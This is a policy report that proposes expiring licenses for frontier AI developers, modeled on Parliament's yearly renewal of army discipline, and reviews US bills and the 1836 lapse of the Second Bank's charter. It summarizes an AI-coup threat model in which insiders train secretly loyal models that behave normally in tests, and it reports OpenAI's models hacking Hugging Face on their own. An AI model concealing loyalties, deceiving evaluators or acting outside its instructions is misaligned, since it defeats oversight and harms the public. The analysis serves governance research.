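# Designing expiring licenses for frontier AI developers on the model of army renewal

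## How army renewal works and what problem it would address in AI

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of its time. An expiring license would give such a company legal permission to train and use the most capable models for a fixed term. Doing so without a license would be illegal, so the company would have to stop when the term ended unless a public authority had agreed to extend it. The idea is modeled on British constitutional history. Since 1689 the government has needed Parliament's consent to keep a standing army in peacetime, and the law that lets commanders enforce discipline still expires unless Parliament renews it.

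Writers on AI policy have proposed many licensing schemes, but no known published scheme copies army renewal. Anyone who wants such a license has to combine parts that lawmakers have tried separately in other fields but nobody has tried together.

### Parliament's consent to the army

The Bill of Rights of 1689, which official papers date to 1688 by an older reckoning, declared it illegal to raise or keep a standing army within the kingdom in peacetime without Parliament's consent. James II, whom Parliament had just replaced, had built up an army on his own authority, and members had seen how a ruler with obedient troops might govern without Parliament. They still needed soldiers because a war with France was beginning, so they gave their consent for limited periods. The first Mutiny Act, also passed in 1689, allowed courts martial to punish mutiny and desertion for only a matter of months,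 after which the Crown had to ask again.

Army renewal combines a permanent ban on keeping an army without consent with a consent that expires, and a licensing system modeled on it would need both. Most sunset clauses (provisions that end a law on a set date unless the legislature extends it) have no permanent ban behind them. If a law requiring AI companies to report on safety expires, the companies become freer, whereas the government loses power when the army's law expires, because the ban still applies and the exception does not. A licensing statute that put the ban and the licenses under one expiry date would free every developer at once if the legislature did nothing.

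The current law is the Armed Forces Act 2006, which has governed the forces since 2009. It combined the separate disciplinary systems of the navy, army and air force into one. The Act makes it an offense for a soldier to be insubordinate, to disobey a lawful command, or to do anything, anywhere in the world, that would be a crime in England and Wales. A commanding officer can try minor cases at a summary hearing. More serious cases go to the Court Martial, which has a civilian judge, three or six lay members, and sentencing powers similar to those of the Crown Court. The Act is also the legal basis for enlistment, pay and the handling of complaints, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Armed Forces Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026).

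Parliament keeps the Armed Forces Act 2006 in force in two ways. Every five years it passes a new Armed Forces Act, a pattern that goes back to the 1950s. The new Act goes through all the stages of ordinary legislation, and members can amend it. In the years between, an Order in Council can extend the 2006 Act by up to a year. This is a short instrument that ministers draft and that each House can approve or reject but not amend. Section 382 originally set the 2006 Act to expire one year after Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval that turns a bill into law. Orders could extend it, but not beyond the end of 2011. New Acts in 2011, 2016 and 2021 each moved that limit by five years. A normal cycle therefore consists of one Act and four orders, which gives Parliament a chance to refuse renewal every year.

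An order contains very little. The 2023 order moved the expiry date back by a year, to the end of 14 December 2024, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Armed Forces Act 2006 (Continuation) Order 2023* (2023). The Commons approved the 2025 order without a vote, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Armed Forces Act 2006 (Continuation) Order 2025* (2025).

Ministers who ask Parliament to renew the 2006 Act also explain what would happen if it expired. The forces would still exist, armed and owing allegiance to the Crown, but the powers that keep them disciplined would end, and no commanding officer could punish a soldier who ignored an order. The Act covers the whole path of a case, and a speaker in the Commons debate in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 2nd July 2025* (2025) listed the offenses, their investigation, arrest, custody and charge. Commanders need enforceable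 obedience every day and can get it only from Parliament. This account of expiry is a legal forecast, because Parliament has renewed the Act every time so far.

The present cycle ends on 14 December 2026. Lord Coaker, a defense minister, told the Lords in July 2025 that the latest order would keep the Act in force until then and no later (Westminster Brief, *Armed Forces Act 2006 (Continuation) Order 2025*, 2025). The government introduced the Armed Forces Bill 2026 on 15 January, and the Commons finished with it on 22 June. In the Lords, the government lost a vote on military housing by 259 to 173, Forces News reported on 21 October (*Armed Forces Bill*). MPs voted on 24 November on a motion to reject two of the Lords' amendments (Ayes and Noes, *Armed Forces Bill*, 2026). Two days later, with 18 days left, LBC reported that the Bill was still making its way through Parliament, so it did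 not yet have Royal Assent (*Defence Secretary left stumped by Nick Ferrari over ‘Dad’s Army’ call-up age*).

Once the Bill passes, the 2006 Act will stay in force for one year from that date. Under clause 1 of the Bill, yearly orders can then extend it to the end of 2031 at the latest.

The housing dispute is a fair example of how a renewal deadline works in practice. The amendment's supporters used a bill that the government needed by a certain day to press for better accommodation, without challenging the army's legal basis. The Ministry of Defence notes that five-yearly Acts commonly include measures outside the justice system, and the 2026 Bill also covers drones and the recall of reservists. A renewal bill for AI would probably also attract measures unrelated to the renewal itself.

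Parliament also controls the size of the armed forces. Under a procedure called Votes A, ministers request a maximum number of personnel for each service. The Ministry of Defence also traces control over the Army's size to the Bill of Rights. In AI, the usual measure of size is training computation, and a compute threshold is the number of operations (FLOP) above which a rule applies. In a licensing scheme, the threshold would determine who needs a license. A cap on how much a license holder may build would be a separate rule, closer to Votes A.

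### What a few insiders could do

In AI, renewal might check the danger that a small group, or even one person, uses advanced systems to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that heads of state, military officers and the leaders of the companies that build these systems could do this.

They argue that anyone who has tried to take over a country has needed other people to control the streets and run the ministries. Those people can refuse or change their minds, and coups fail when enough of them do. If AI systems could do the same work, plotters would not need their cooperation. Society would lose some of this protection as machines took over these jobs, even if no law changed.

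Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could turn into a coup. In the first, an organization openly deploys AI systems that obey its leader ahead of the law or the constitution. The second is secret loyalty, where an insider trains a model to serve him while it behaves normally in tests. If that model later helps to build its successors, they may inherit the loyalty, and an inspector who looks only at the newest system will find it hard to trace. In the third, a few people have exclusive access to the best models and, without tampering with them, gain an advantage in strategy, weapons design, persuasion or hacking that outsiders cannot match.

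Internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own models inside the company, matters so much to the argument because the developer has exclusive access to its unreleased models. An executive who controls a data center could set a very large number of copies of an unreleased model to work on a private project, and the public might not know the model existed. Rules that apply only once a product goes on sale would come too late to prevent this.

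Davidson and his co-authors present this scenario as a risk to prepare for. It would require AI that can replace human cooperation across a wide range of tasks, including some that involve physical force, and one group getting well ahead of everyone else. A skeptic can reply that several companies with similar models would expose or resist one another, and that a government with soldiers can still cut the power to a building. Davidson and his co-authors answer the first objection by arguing that a modest lead could widen quickly once AI systems do much of the research on their successors. The second objection weakens as armies hand more of their work to AI. How likely any of this is remains a matter of judgment, but an expiring license could be justified even if it is unlikely, provided the harm would be severe and hard to undo and the benefits of the check would outweigh its burdens.

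The proposed remedies include rules about what AI systems may help with, audits for hidden loyalties, security that holds against insiders, and access to powerful capabilities for more than one party. Each depends on someone outside the inner circle being able to insist on it. A permanent permission gives outsiders little leverage, since the company already has what it needs and can treat each request for access as a favor. If the permission ends on a known date, the company needs consent to continue, and a legislature or regulator can make that consent depend on an audit, much as the Parliaments of the 1690s could demand redress of grievances in return for funding an army.

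Renewal would also change the position of people who have no part in a plot. Once a license expires, an engineer who starts a training run or a cloud provider who rents out the chips is helping with something unlawful, and both know it without having to judge the executives' intentions. Most of an expired license's force would probably come from its effect on these staff and suppliers, who might stop when it runs out even though conspirators ready to overthrow a government will not. The argument about labor also applies here, because the fewer people a developer needs, the fewer there are to refuse. Expiry would therefore work best while frontier companies still depend on many people and on outside suppliers. If lawmakers adopt a scheme after that changes, it would need some technical means of stopping the machines, which is the nearest thing AI has to the loss of military discipline.

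The army precedent also differs from the AI case in that Parliament's rule restrains the executive, which commands the army, while a license restrains a private company, which the executive itself may license. *AI-Enabled Coups* includes heads of state among the possible usurpers. Giving a president sole power over renewal could therefore make matters worse, because he could use it to demand a developer's loyalty. The British arrangement avoids this by leaving the final vote to the legislature.

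### Lapse and revocation

A permission lapses when its term runs out and nobody renews it. An authority revokes a permission when it withdraws it before the term ends, and it must justify that decision. Both leave the company without a license, but the authority has to act to revoke a license, whereas anyone who wants to prevent a lapse has to get the license renewed.

Suppose a developer holds a license until the end of December. In June an engineer tells the regulator that three executives are running an unreleased model with its activity logs turned off. If revocation is the only tool, the regulator must open a case, gather proof, give the company a hearing and write a decision that will survive in court. The proof would be in logs on the company's own machines, and those logs may not exist. The company denies the story, its lawyers ask a judge to suspend any order, and training continues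 in the meantime. If the regulator is short of staff, or if a minister wants to avoid a fight with a large employer, the regulator does nothing and the license stays in force.

If the license has an expiry date, the regulator can use the same tip differently. The company has to apply for a new term in the autumn, and the regulator asks it to show what the model did in June. The executives may have a good answer. If they refuse to give one, or if the missing logs leave the matter open, the regulator can decline to renew without proving a plot, and the license expires on the last day of December. The company must win new approval to continue, so the state does not have to act and justify itself as it would in a revocation.

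The same feature can hurt an innocent company, because a deadlocked legislature or a backlogged agency would shut down a developer that had done everything right. When officials fail to act, the public bears the harm under revocation and the license holder bears it under lapse. The choice between them depends on which mistake is worse, and the coup argument favors lapse only to the extent that a wrongly continued permission could do irreversible harm. A scheme can use both, with revocation for urgent cases during a term.

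The contrast is also less sharp in practice than on paper. When an agency refuses to extend a license, a court may well ask it for reasons, particularly if the company has invested in the expectation of renewal. A legislature does not have to give reasons for declining to pass a bill. Because it matters who decides, this report distinguishes two kinds of renewal. Statute renewal is a legislature's vote to extend the law under which an authority issues all licenses, and it corresponds to the Armed Forces Acts and the yearly orders. License renewal is a decision, usually an agency's, to extend one developer's license. The army has no equivalent of license renewal, since Parliament does not vote on each regiment separately.

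Some rules must also bind a developer after its license expires. An army still has its weapons when the law authorizing it expires, and a company still has its trained models, which others could steal or its own executives could keep running. Custody duties, the obligations to secure, monitor and report on existing models, therefore continue after a lapse. If they ended with the license, the models would be less safe than before.

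Lawmakers may want to soften the deadline with a hold-over rule, which protects applicants from a slow agency by keeping an expired license in force while a renewal is pending. Unless the rule had its own time limit, however, a company could apply just before its license expired and keep training for as long as the agency took to decide.

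## Review the licenses proposed so far

No company in the United States needs a federal license to train an advanced AI model, release it or run it in-house. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a process for developers to share models with the government before public release. Taking part is voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The government can still restrict developers by other means, as it did that month when it placed export controls on Anthropic's models.

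Scholars, campaigners and members of Congress have proposed several kinds of permission. This section compares each with army renewal on four points: who or what holds the permission, which activity it covers, how long it lasts, and what happens when it ends. Most of the drafters cover the first two in detail but say little or nothing about the last two.

### Permission for each model

In the summer of 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues) set out what a government would need in order to regulate the most capable models: safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials can see what developers are doing, and some way to make developers comply. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though according to a note in the paper, not every author endorses every claim.

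The paper offers a lighter and a heavier option for compliance. A supervisory authority could look for violations and punish them, or the government could license the deployment of frontier models "and potentially the development". The word "potentially" matters because a license for deployment alone would not cover a developer's internal use of its models. The paper also warns that a badly balanced regime would stifle innovation. Its summary doesn't say how long a license would last, but it calls for a new risk assessment whenever important information about a deployed model comes to light. Reviews would therefore depend on new information rather than a fixed schedule. A developer could put off such a review by not disclosing what its model can do, but that would not delay a review set for a fixed date.

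Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) worked out a full procedure for a form of approval regulation, in which a firm may not sell a product, and sometimes may not develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments. Salvador modeled the procedure mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies types of aircraft.

The process would apply to any model whose planned training exceeds a large compute threshold. Before training starts, the firm would need a Training Authorization, which records the design, the timetable and a forecast of how the model's capabilities will grow, and confirms that the agreed security measures are in place. During training, the regulator and the firm would draw up a list of requirements for legal deployment, and the firm would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the firm would run the experiments and the regulator would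 check the results. A model that met every requirement would receive a deployment card, with conditions on its use and security duties that continue after release.

Salvador's outline sets no expiry date for the authorization or the card. This resembles the aviation rules, under which an aircraft type certificate stays valid until its holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends or revokes it.

When each model needs its own approval, a company has to return to the regulator only when it trains a new one. While it keeps training, that may be more often than a yearly license would require. But suppose it trains a model in March, gets it certified in June and then applies for nothing more, because the model is already good enough for what its chief executive has in mind. He can run thousands of copies on a private project for years without facing another decision by the regulator. A fixed term would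 be a check on the continued use of existing models as well as on the development of more capable ones. Salvador recognizes part of this problem, listing unsanctioned deployment, including deployment inside the firm, first among five challenges the scheme would face.

### Permission for the company

The campaign group ControlAI wants Congress to license the industry at three points. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would require developers to get a training license for any model above 10^25 FLOP and to submit plans for managing risk and for shutting the system down. Cloud providers and data centers able to perform more than 10^17 operations per second would need a compute license, and would have to track their hardware and know who their customers are. Companies that build products on a licensed model would need an application license stating the purpose and the sector. The regulator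 would grant this license automatically if the product closely resembled one it had already licensed and added no significant capability.

A data center at the compute license's threshold, running at full capacity, would take a little over three years to reach 10^25 operations. The compute license would therefore cover data centers much smaller than those a developer would normally use for a licensed training run, making it harder to piece together an unlicensed run from rented computing capacity. When a developer loses its permission, the regulator could also deal with the supplier of its machines.

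ControlAI states no term for any of the three licenses. An AI Security Board could order a dangerous model or application to shut down while its license was still in force. The regulator itself would have permanent statutory authorization, unlike the Armed Forces Acts, which expire unless Parliament renews them. The plan sets terms only for the commissioners who would run the agency. The President would nominate them and the Senate would confirm them, with seats split almost evenly between the parties. Congress would thus have a regular say over who supervises the companies, but no regular vote on whether the companies may continue.

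In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that most drafters have chosen poorly whom the law should cover. They would apply it to large AI developers, identified by something like yearly spending on AI research or on computing power, rather than to particular models.

Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Shortly before the veto, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that gave better answers when it had more time to work on a question, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but it would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold for training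 computation.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that nobody has settled how to count training compute. A developer may use one model to produce training data for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier point, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to include those operations in the total. In their hardest case, a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, which its developer uses to train a successor below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the license requirement covers the successor. If it doesn't, a secret loyalty in the first model could carry over to an unlicensed one.

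A company's total spending is harder to bring below a threshold than one model's training run, though a determined owner could try to split the work among affiliates, so a statute would have to count them together. The approach also suits renewal because Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American firms are at the frontier, few enough for an authority to examine each one thoroughly on a schedule. They give the handling of secret algorithms and sabotage by insiders as examples of what it could examine that no test of a model reveals. However, they do not propose a license, and they leave the duties open, from light to strict. They specify whom to regulate, but not which activity a license would cover, how long it would last or how it would end.

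### The bills before Congress

The most far-reaching bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban developing or deploying a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second part of the definition expressly includes overthrowing the US government, so the drafters had something close to the coup problem in mind.

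Below that level, the bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet department had rules and a review process in place. The pause would apply to systems trained on more than 10^25 operations (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). After the pause, companies would need authorization to develop or distribute qualifying models and a separate approval to deploy them (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). The head of the department could adjust the definition of "advanced" as technology changes and would have complete access to the companies' data centers and digital systems (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*).

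The sponsors' summary gives no term for an authorization, and the enforcement powers it describes work like revocation. A company would lose its authorization for misconduct, which Sanders and Casar call a "corporate death penalty", and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or make it inoperative.

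The bill nevertheless comes closer to the Bill of Rights of 1689 than any other proposal in Congress, because it starts with a ban and allows exceptions. Government delay would keep advanced development illegal during the pause, but once the department had issued its rules and authorized a company, delay would let that company continue. Parliament has to renew its consent to the army, whereas under this bill the government would consent only once. Limiting each authorization to one or two years would need only a short amendment, but it would considerably change the relationship between the department and the companies.

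S. 4214, another bill before the U.S. Congress, has the same one-time structure. It would impose a moratorium on data centers until legislation is enacted. The moratorium would stay in place if Congress deadlocked, but a single law would end it permanently.

When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, it was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. In November the Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found the party eager to act on AI but undecided about how, and some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special AI panel that might take over part of their work. Pending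 bills die when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs.

Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) contains the clearest expiry date. It would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing program for advanced AI systems within 90 days. The program would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its system and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation.

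This condition is weaker than a license. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found, but the bill does not require a system to pass the tests, so a developer that cooperated fully could deploy one that did badly. The bill also defines "deploy" narrowly, as releasing a system, selling it or giving access to it outside the developer's custody. A company that only used a model internally would have to join the program and answer the department's requests, but the bill would not stop it from running the model.

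The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The bar on deploying without taking part in the program is in a different section and has no end date, and the text does not specify what would happen to it when the program ended. On a literal reading, nobody could then lawfully deploy an advanced system, because there would be no program to take part in. That would be a lapse much like the army's. A court would more likely hold that the duty to take part ended with the program, which would leave every developer free to deploy. Unless Congress settled the point, which it could do in one sentence, neither the companies nor the public would know in the seventh year who had more to lose from a failure to renew.

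The bill may also lead to licensing later. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, including recommended licensing requirements, and update it every year while the program ran. The program would also have to develop options for dealing with superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, and the bill lists nationalization as one option.

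Other proposals would license the people who check developers. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, provides for licensed outside auditors called independent verification organizations. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and California's SB 813 would also license verifiers instead of developers. A fixed term on such a license would give the government leverage over the auditor. If an auditor lost its license, the developer would hire another and keep training in the meantime, unless the law made training depend on a current audit.

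The Great American AI Act draft does contain an expiry date, but it applies to the override of state laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and that states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. The states would then regain their powers unless Congress extended the override.

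A bipartisan House bill of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it judged capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill's sponsors cited an incident that month in which OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. A shutdown order could quickly stop a danger the department knew about, but it would be much less useful against a hidden one.

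### What developers would accept

The leading developers called for regulation in 2026, but the versions they favor let a company go ahead when the government does nothing. Under OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026, a federal evaluator would examine models but would neither approve nor block their release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized a similar framework. The framework's central requirement is an evaluation before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body. CAISI cannot stop a release, and developers may go ahead if it misses a deadline.

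The institute objects that such a requirement restrains developers only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If CAISI fell three months behind under the framework, three months of models would reach the public without a finished evaluation. Under an expiring license with no hold-over rule in the statute, the same backlog at the licensing agency would force companies whose terms ended in that period to stop the licensed work. Developers have an obvious interest in the framework's approach, but they also have a fair argument for it, since they would otherwise be penalized for delays they did not cause.

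The institute also points out that Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents count. Any renewal test would face the same difficulty. If a license depended on reporting "critical safety incidents", a regulator would find it hard to refuse renewal until somebody had defined the term.

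Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, relaying reports by Reuters and Politico, describes a draft bill connected with Anthropic. The bill would let the government halt the release or use of a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from biological weapons, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would examine the companies periodically, and the companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an immediate danger would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Department of Commerce.

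The department would then have to ask a judge to stop the model, because the bill expressly denies every department and official the power to suspend development, deployment or internal use on their own authority. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill takes up proposals the company made earlier in the year. The bill protects developers from arbitrary officials, but it would do little against a quiet takeover from inside a company. A secretly loyal model might show no imminent danger until its owner used it, and political control is not among the three sources of risk the bill covers.

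Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed another restraint in an essay of 30 November 2026: a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for each new model. This restriction would expire by itself, leaving the company free again. American drug law once relied on a deadline of similar length. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the law Congress passed the next year gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to refuse a new drug. As Salvador recounts, Congress lengthened the period to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. New AI models replace old ones much faster than new drugs do, so a six-month delay would be a relatively greater burden for an AI developer than for a drug company. Still, the history suggests that a regulator with a short deadline may not have time to find a product's dangers.

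### Where the expiry dates fall

None of these proposals sets a date on which a developer's permission to train would end unless renewed. The two clear expiry dates in the congressional texts apply to Hawley's testing program and to the override of state law. Sunset clauses in AI bills therefore seem more likely to apply to programs and overrides than to permissions, though two examples are weak evidence for a general rule. The evidence on verifiers is even weaker, because several bills would license them but a license can be permanent.

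One explanation is that legislators put end dates on what they regard as departures from normal practice. A new federal testing program is an experiment, and an override takes away powers that states ordinarily have. Training a model is still ordinary business in American law, so a drafter sees nothing that needs to expire. Some authors may also have meant to let the future regulator set the license term. But an agency that could set the term by rule could also lengthen it by rule, and the legislature would lose the recurring vote that gives army renewal its force.

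The override resembles the army's position more than its subject would suggest. Companies can wait for a testing program to end, but when the override ends they face state laws again, so they have to persuade Congress to vote for it if they want to keep their protection. Under a fixed-term license, developers would have to seek renewal in the same way to keep training models. Some critics would add that such a license favors established companies.

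| Proposal | Who or what it covers | Activity | Term | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Frontier models and their developers | Deployment, possibly development | None in the summary | New information leads to a new risk assessment |
| Salvador | Each model above a compute threshold | Training, then deployment | None in the outline | Security duties continue after deployment |
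| ControlAI | Developers, data centers, makers of applications | Training above 10^25 FLOP, large-scale computing, applications | None stated | A board can order a shutdown at any time |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Large developers, identified by spending | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developers of advanced models | Development, distribution, deployment | None in the sponsors' summary | Violators lose authorization |
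| S. 2938 | Developers of advanced systems | Deployment outside the company | Seven years for the program, none for the bar on deployment | Testing stops; effect on the bar unclear |
| Great American AI Act draft | Outside verifiers; state governments | Auditing developers; state laws on model development | Three years for the override | States regain their powers |
| FRONTIER Act | Outside verifiers | Checking developers | None for developers | Developers hold no license that could end |
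| OpenAI's blueprint | Models awaiting release | Release | No permission needed | The evaluator cannot block release |
| Draft bill connected with Anthropic | Models that pose an imminent grave risk | Release and use | No permission needed | A judge can halt the model |
| Amodei's essay | Each new model | Going ahead with a new model | Wait of 60 to 90 days | The restriction ends |

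## Translate the loss of military discipline into AI terms

Lawmakers who want a developer's license to expire have to decide what the company would lose when it does. The army is a useful model because on expiry it would lose its power to punish disobedience but keep almost everything else.

If the Armed Forces Act 2006 expired, ordinary employment law would not replace the duty to obey commands. Earl Howe, a defense minister, told the House of Lords in March 2018 that members of the forces have no contracts of employment and so no duties as employees (Parallel Parliament, *Armed Forces Act (Continuation) Order 2018 Debate*, 2018).

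Three years earlier, Lord Rosser, a Labour peer, had asked Howe whether military action after expiry would be impractical or actually illegal. Howe replied that, as he understood it, it would be both, and offered to take expert advice and clarify the point in writing (Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces Act (Continuation) Order 2015 Debate* (2015)). After more than three centuries of renewals, the minister in charge was unsure of the full legal effect of a lapse. An AI statute would have to specify the legal effect of expiry, because a developer's lawyers would exploit any doubt.

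Rosser's distinction matters even more for AI. Nobody would have to enforce the expiry for military discipline to fail, since a soldier could ignore the next order. A data center, however, keeps running after its license expires until somebody turns it off.

A developer's staff, data centers, trained models and money correspond roughly to the army's soldiers, barracks and weapons. A counterpart to discipline is harder to find. The staff work under contracts, which rest on ordinary law and would survive a lapse of the license. The models follow instructions because of how the company trained them, and no statute can withdraw that obedience. Lawmakers would have to find some other legal support whose removal would leave the company in existence but unable to use most of its power. Ideally the loss would take effect at once, so that nobody could use the delay to finish a plot. The loss would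 also have to be reversible, or officials would be too afraid to let it happen over a missed audit, and it should leave the most dangerous assets under guard.

### What a developer could lose

The mildest option is to end permission to build more capable models. Engineers can stop a training run the same day and later resume close to where they left off, because they save copies of the model at intervals. The company keeps its customers, so it can go on paying its security staff. But it would be as powerful the day after expiry as the day before, and a chief executive who planned to misuse an existing model could still do so. This is like Parliament forbidding the army to buy new tanks but leaving it able to discipline its soldiers.

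Permission to operate existing models is a closer equivalent of military discipline. Model weights are files that do nothing until someone runs them on chips. A company barred from running its models, for customers or for itself, still owns the weights but loses nearly all use of them. It can resume quickly once it has a new license.

The drawback is that hospitals, software firms and government offices that relied on the models would lose them on the same day. The developer would lose most of its income, and its security staff might leave during a long lapse. If the developer uses its own models to detect intruders, a complete ban would also disable part of its security.

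Congress could instead leave training and operation alone and let legal privileges expire. Protection from liability is a weak candidate because losing it would matter only after someone was harmed and sued, perhaps years later. Ending an override of state law would affect a company only in states with laws ready to apply. Losing public contracts could hurt a company immediately, but the government can often cancel contracts without waiting for an expiry date, and its own agencies would lose the service. Congress would also have to grant a privilege before it could let one lapse, and the override of state laws on AI models is still only a draft.

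Secrecy agreements look most like military discipline, because companies use them to punish staff who talk. If courts stopped enforcing them once a developer's license expired, an engineer could tell the regulator about a hidden model without fear of a lawsuit. But he could also take the company's training methods to a competitor or a foreign government, and renewing the license would not make them secret again. A narrower rule would protect only what staff tell regulators and legislators. That protection should also apply before the license expires, because the regulator needs the information most while the company is still running its models.

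A company could give up all of these privileges and carry on. A large American bank did much the same in 1836.

### A bank that outlived its charter

Congress chartered the second Bank of the United States in 1816 for twenty years. The charter, reproduced in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRASER archive, made the bank the normal place for federal deposits and required the government to accept its notes in payment. Congress also promised to charter no competing bank outside the District of Columbia. The bank paid $1.5 million for these advantages. The government took only its notes for federal taxes, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's *The Second Bank of the United States*, so state banks could not offer their customers notes that would pay those taxes.

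The bank asked Congress to renew its charter in January 1832, four years early. Both houses agreed, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill. He believed, among other things, that the bank gave a few private citizens too much power. After winning reelection he moved the government's deposits to state banks, and most of the money had gone by late 1833. The bank therefore lost its most valuable privilege more than two years before its charter expired.

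Nicholas Biddle, the bank's president, responded by limiting credit and calling in loans. He hoped to turn the public against Jackson and win back the deposits, and perhaps the charter. Hill's *The Second Bank of the United States* recounts that the move instead strengthened Jackson's claim that the bank served the wealthy. Campbell, in *Nicholas Biddle and the Bank War*, sees some evidence that Biddle meant to hurt the public to show that the country needed a national bank, while the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Bank War* presents the cuts as protection for the bank and its investors. He may have had both motives. A developer could put similar pressure on Congress by withdrawing its models from customers in the months before a renewal vote, and it could truthfully say it was preparing for expiry.

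The bank's federal charter ended on 3 March 1836. For two more years the bank could use its corporate name to settle lawsuits and accounts and to sell its property, "but not for any other purpose". Pennsylvania had already granted it a state charter on 18 February, and the private stockholders had accepted the next day. On 2 March, the directors transferred all the bank's property to the new corporation. These dates come from an 1838 Senate committee report by Grundy, in *Resurrection Notes*. Grundy complained that nobody had notified the federal government, although it owned part of the bank. The Treasury never got a proper settlement of its share and had to accept an estimate, payable in installments.

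Campbell writes that the new bank had the same $35 million in capital as the old one and much of the same staff. It also took over more than $13 million of the old bank's notes that had come back from circulation. Grundy thought the directors should have canceled these notes, but the new bank paid some of them out again. In October 1837, nineteen months after the charter expired, the value of old notes in circulation rose by more than $340,000.

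Grundy was a political ally of Jackson, and his report is openly hostile to the bank. But Buescher, in *Bank Notes of the Second Bank of the United States*, confirms that the new directors reissued the old notes. They also continued the old bank's books, which later made it hard to separate the affairs of the two banks. Buchanan, in *Speech of Mr. Buchanan, of Pennsylvania, on the Power of the Bank*, argued in 1838 for a bill to stop the reissuing, which had already been going on for some time. The lapse ended the bank's federal privileges, but its business continued under the new bank until 1841, when the new bank failed after a series of bad investments.

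Biddle could turn to Pennsylvania for a charter because no federal law forbade banking without a federal one. An AI license would be harder to escape if Congress banned unlicensed development, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. The developer would then have to seek authorization from a foreign legislature.

The directors made the transfer while the old charter was still in force, so a rule that began on expiry day would have come one day too late. A licensing statute would also need to forbid, throughout the license term, any transfer of model weights without the regulator's approval, and to apply the same duties to whoever received them.

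### Where the comparison fails

Soldiers can refuse orders once the power to punish them ends, but an AI model will carry out the same instructions after its developer's license expires. Models do sometimes act outside their instructions, as OpenAI's did when they hacked Hugging Face, but a change in the law would not cause that. This difference between soldiers and models is a serious weakness in the analogy, because the argument about coups begins with machines replacing people who might have refused orders.

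A lapsed license would affect the people who still run the machines. Courts generally do not enforce a promise to do illegal work. If an engineer refused to start a model after the license expired, the company could not successfully sue him for breach of contract, which puts him in a position fairly close to the soldier's. The company might still fire him, so the statute should forbid firing him for refusing. Where few engineers are left to refuse, a developer could in theory train its models to stop working without a valid license, but executives planning to seize power would control the training and could omit this.

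The British Army also differs from an AI developer in having no domestic rival that could take over its soldiers and weapons. If one developer's license lapsed, its competitors would keep training their own models, hire its staff and perhaps offer to buy its models. A regulator trying to prevent a concentration of power could make it worse by stopping the company in second place while the leader moved further ahead.

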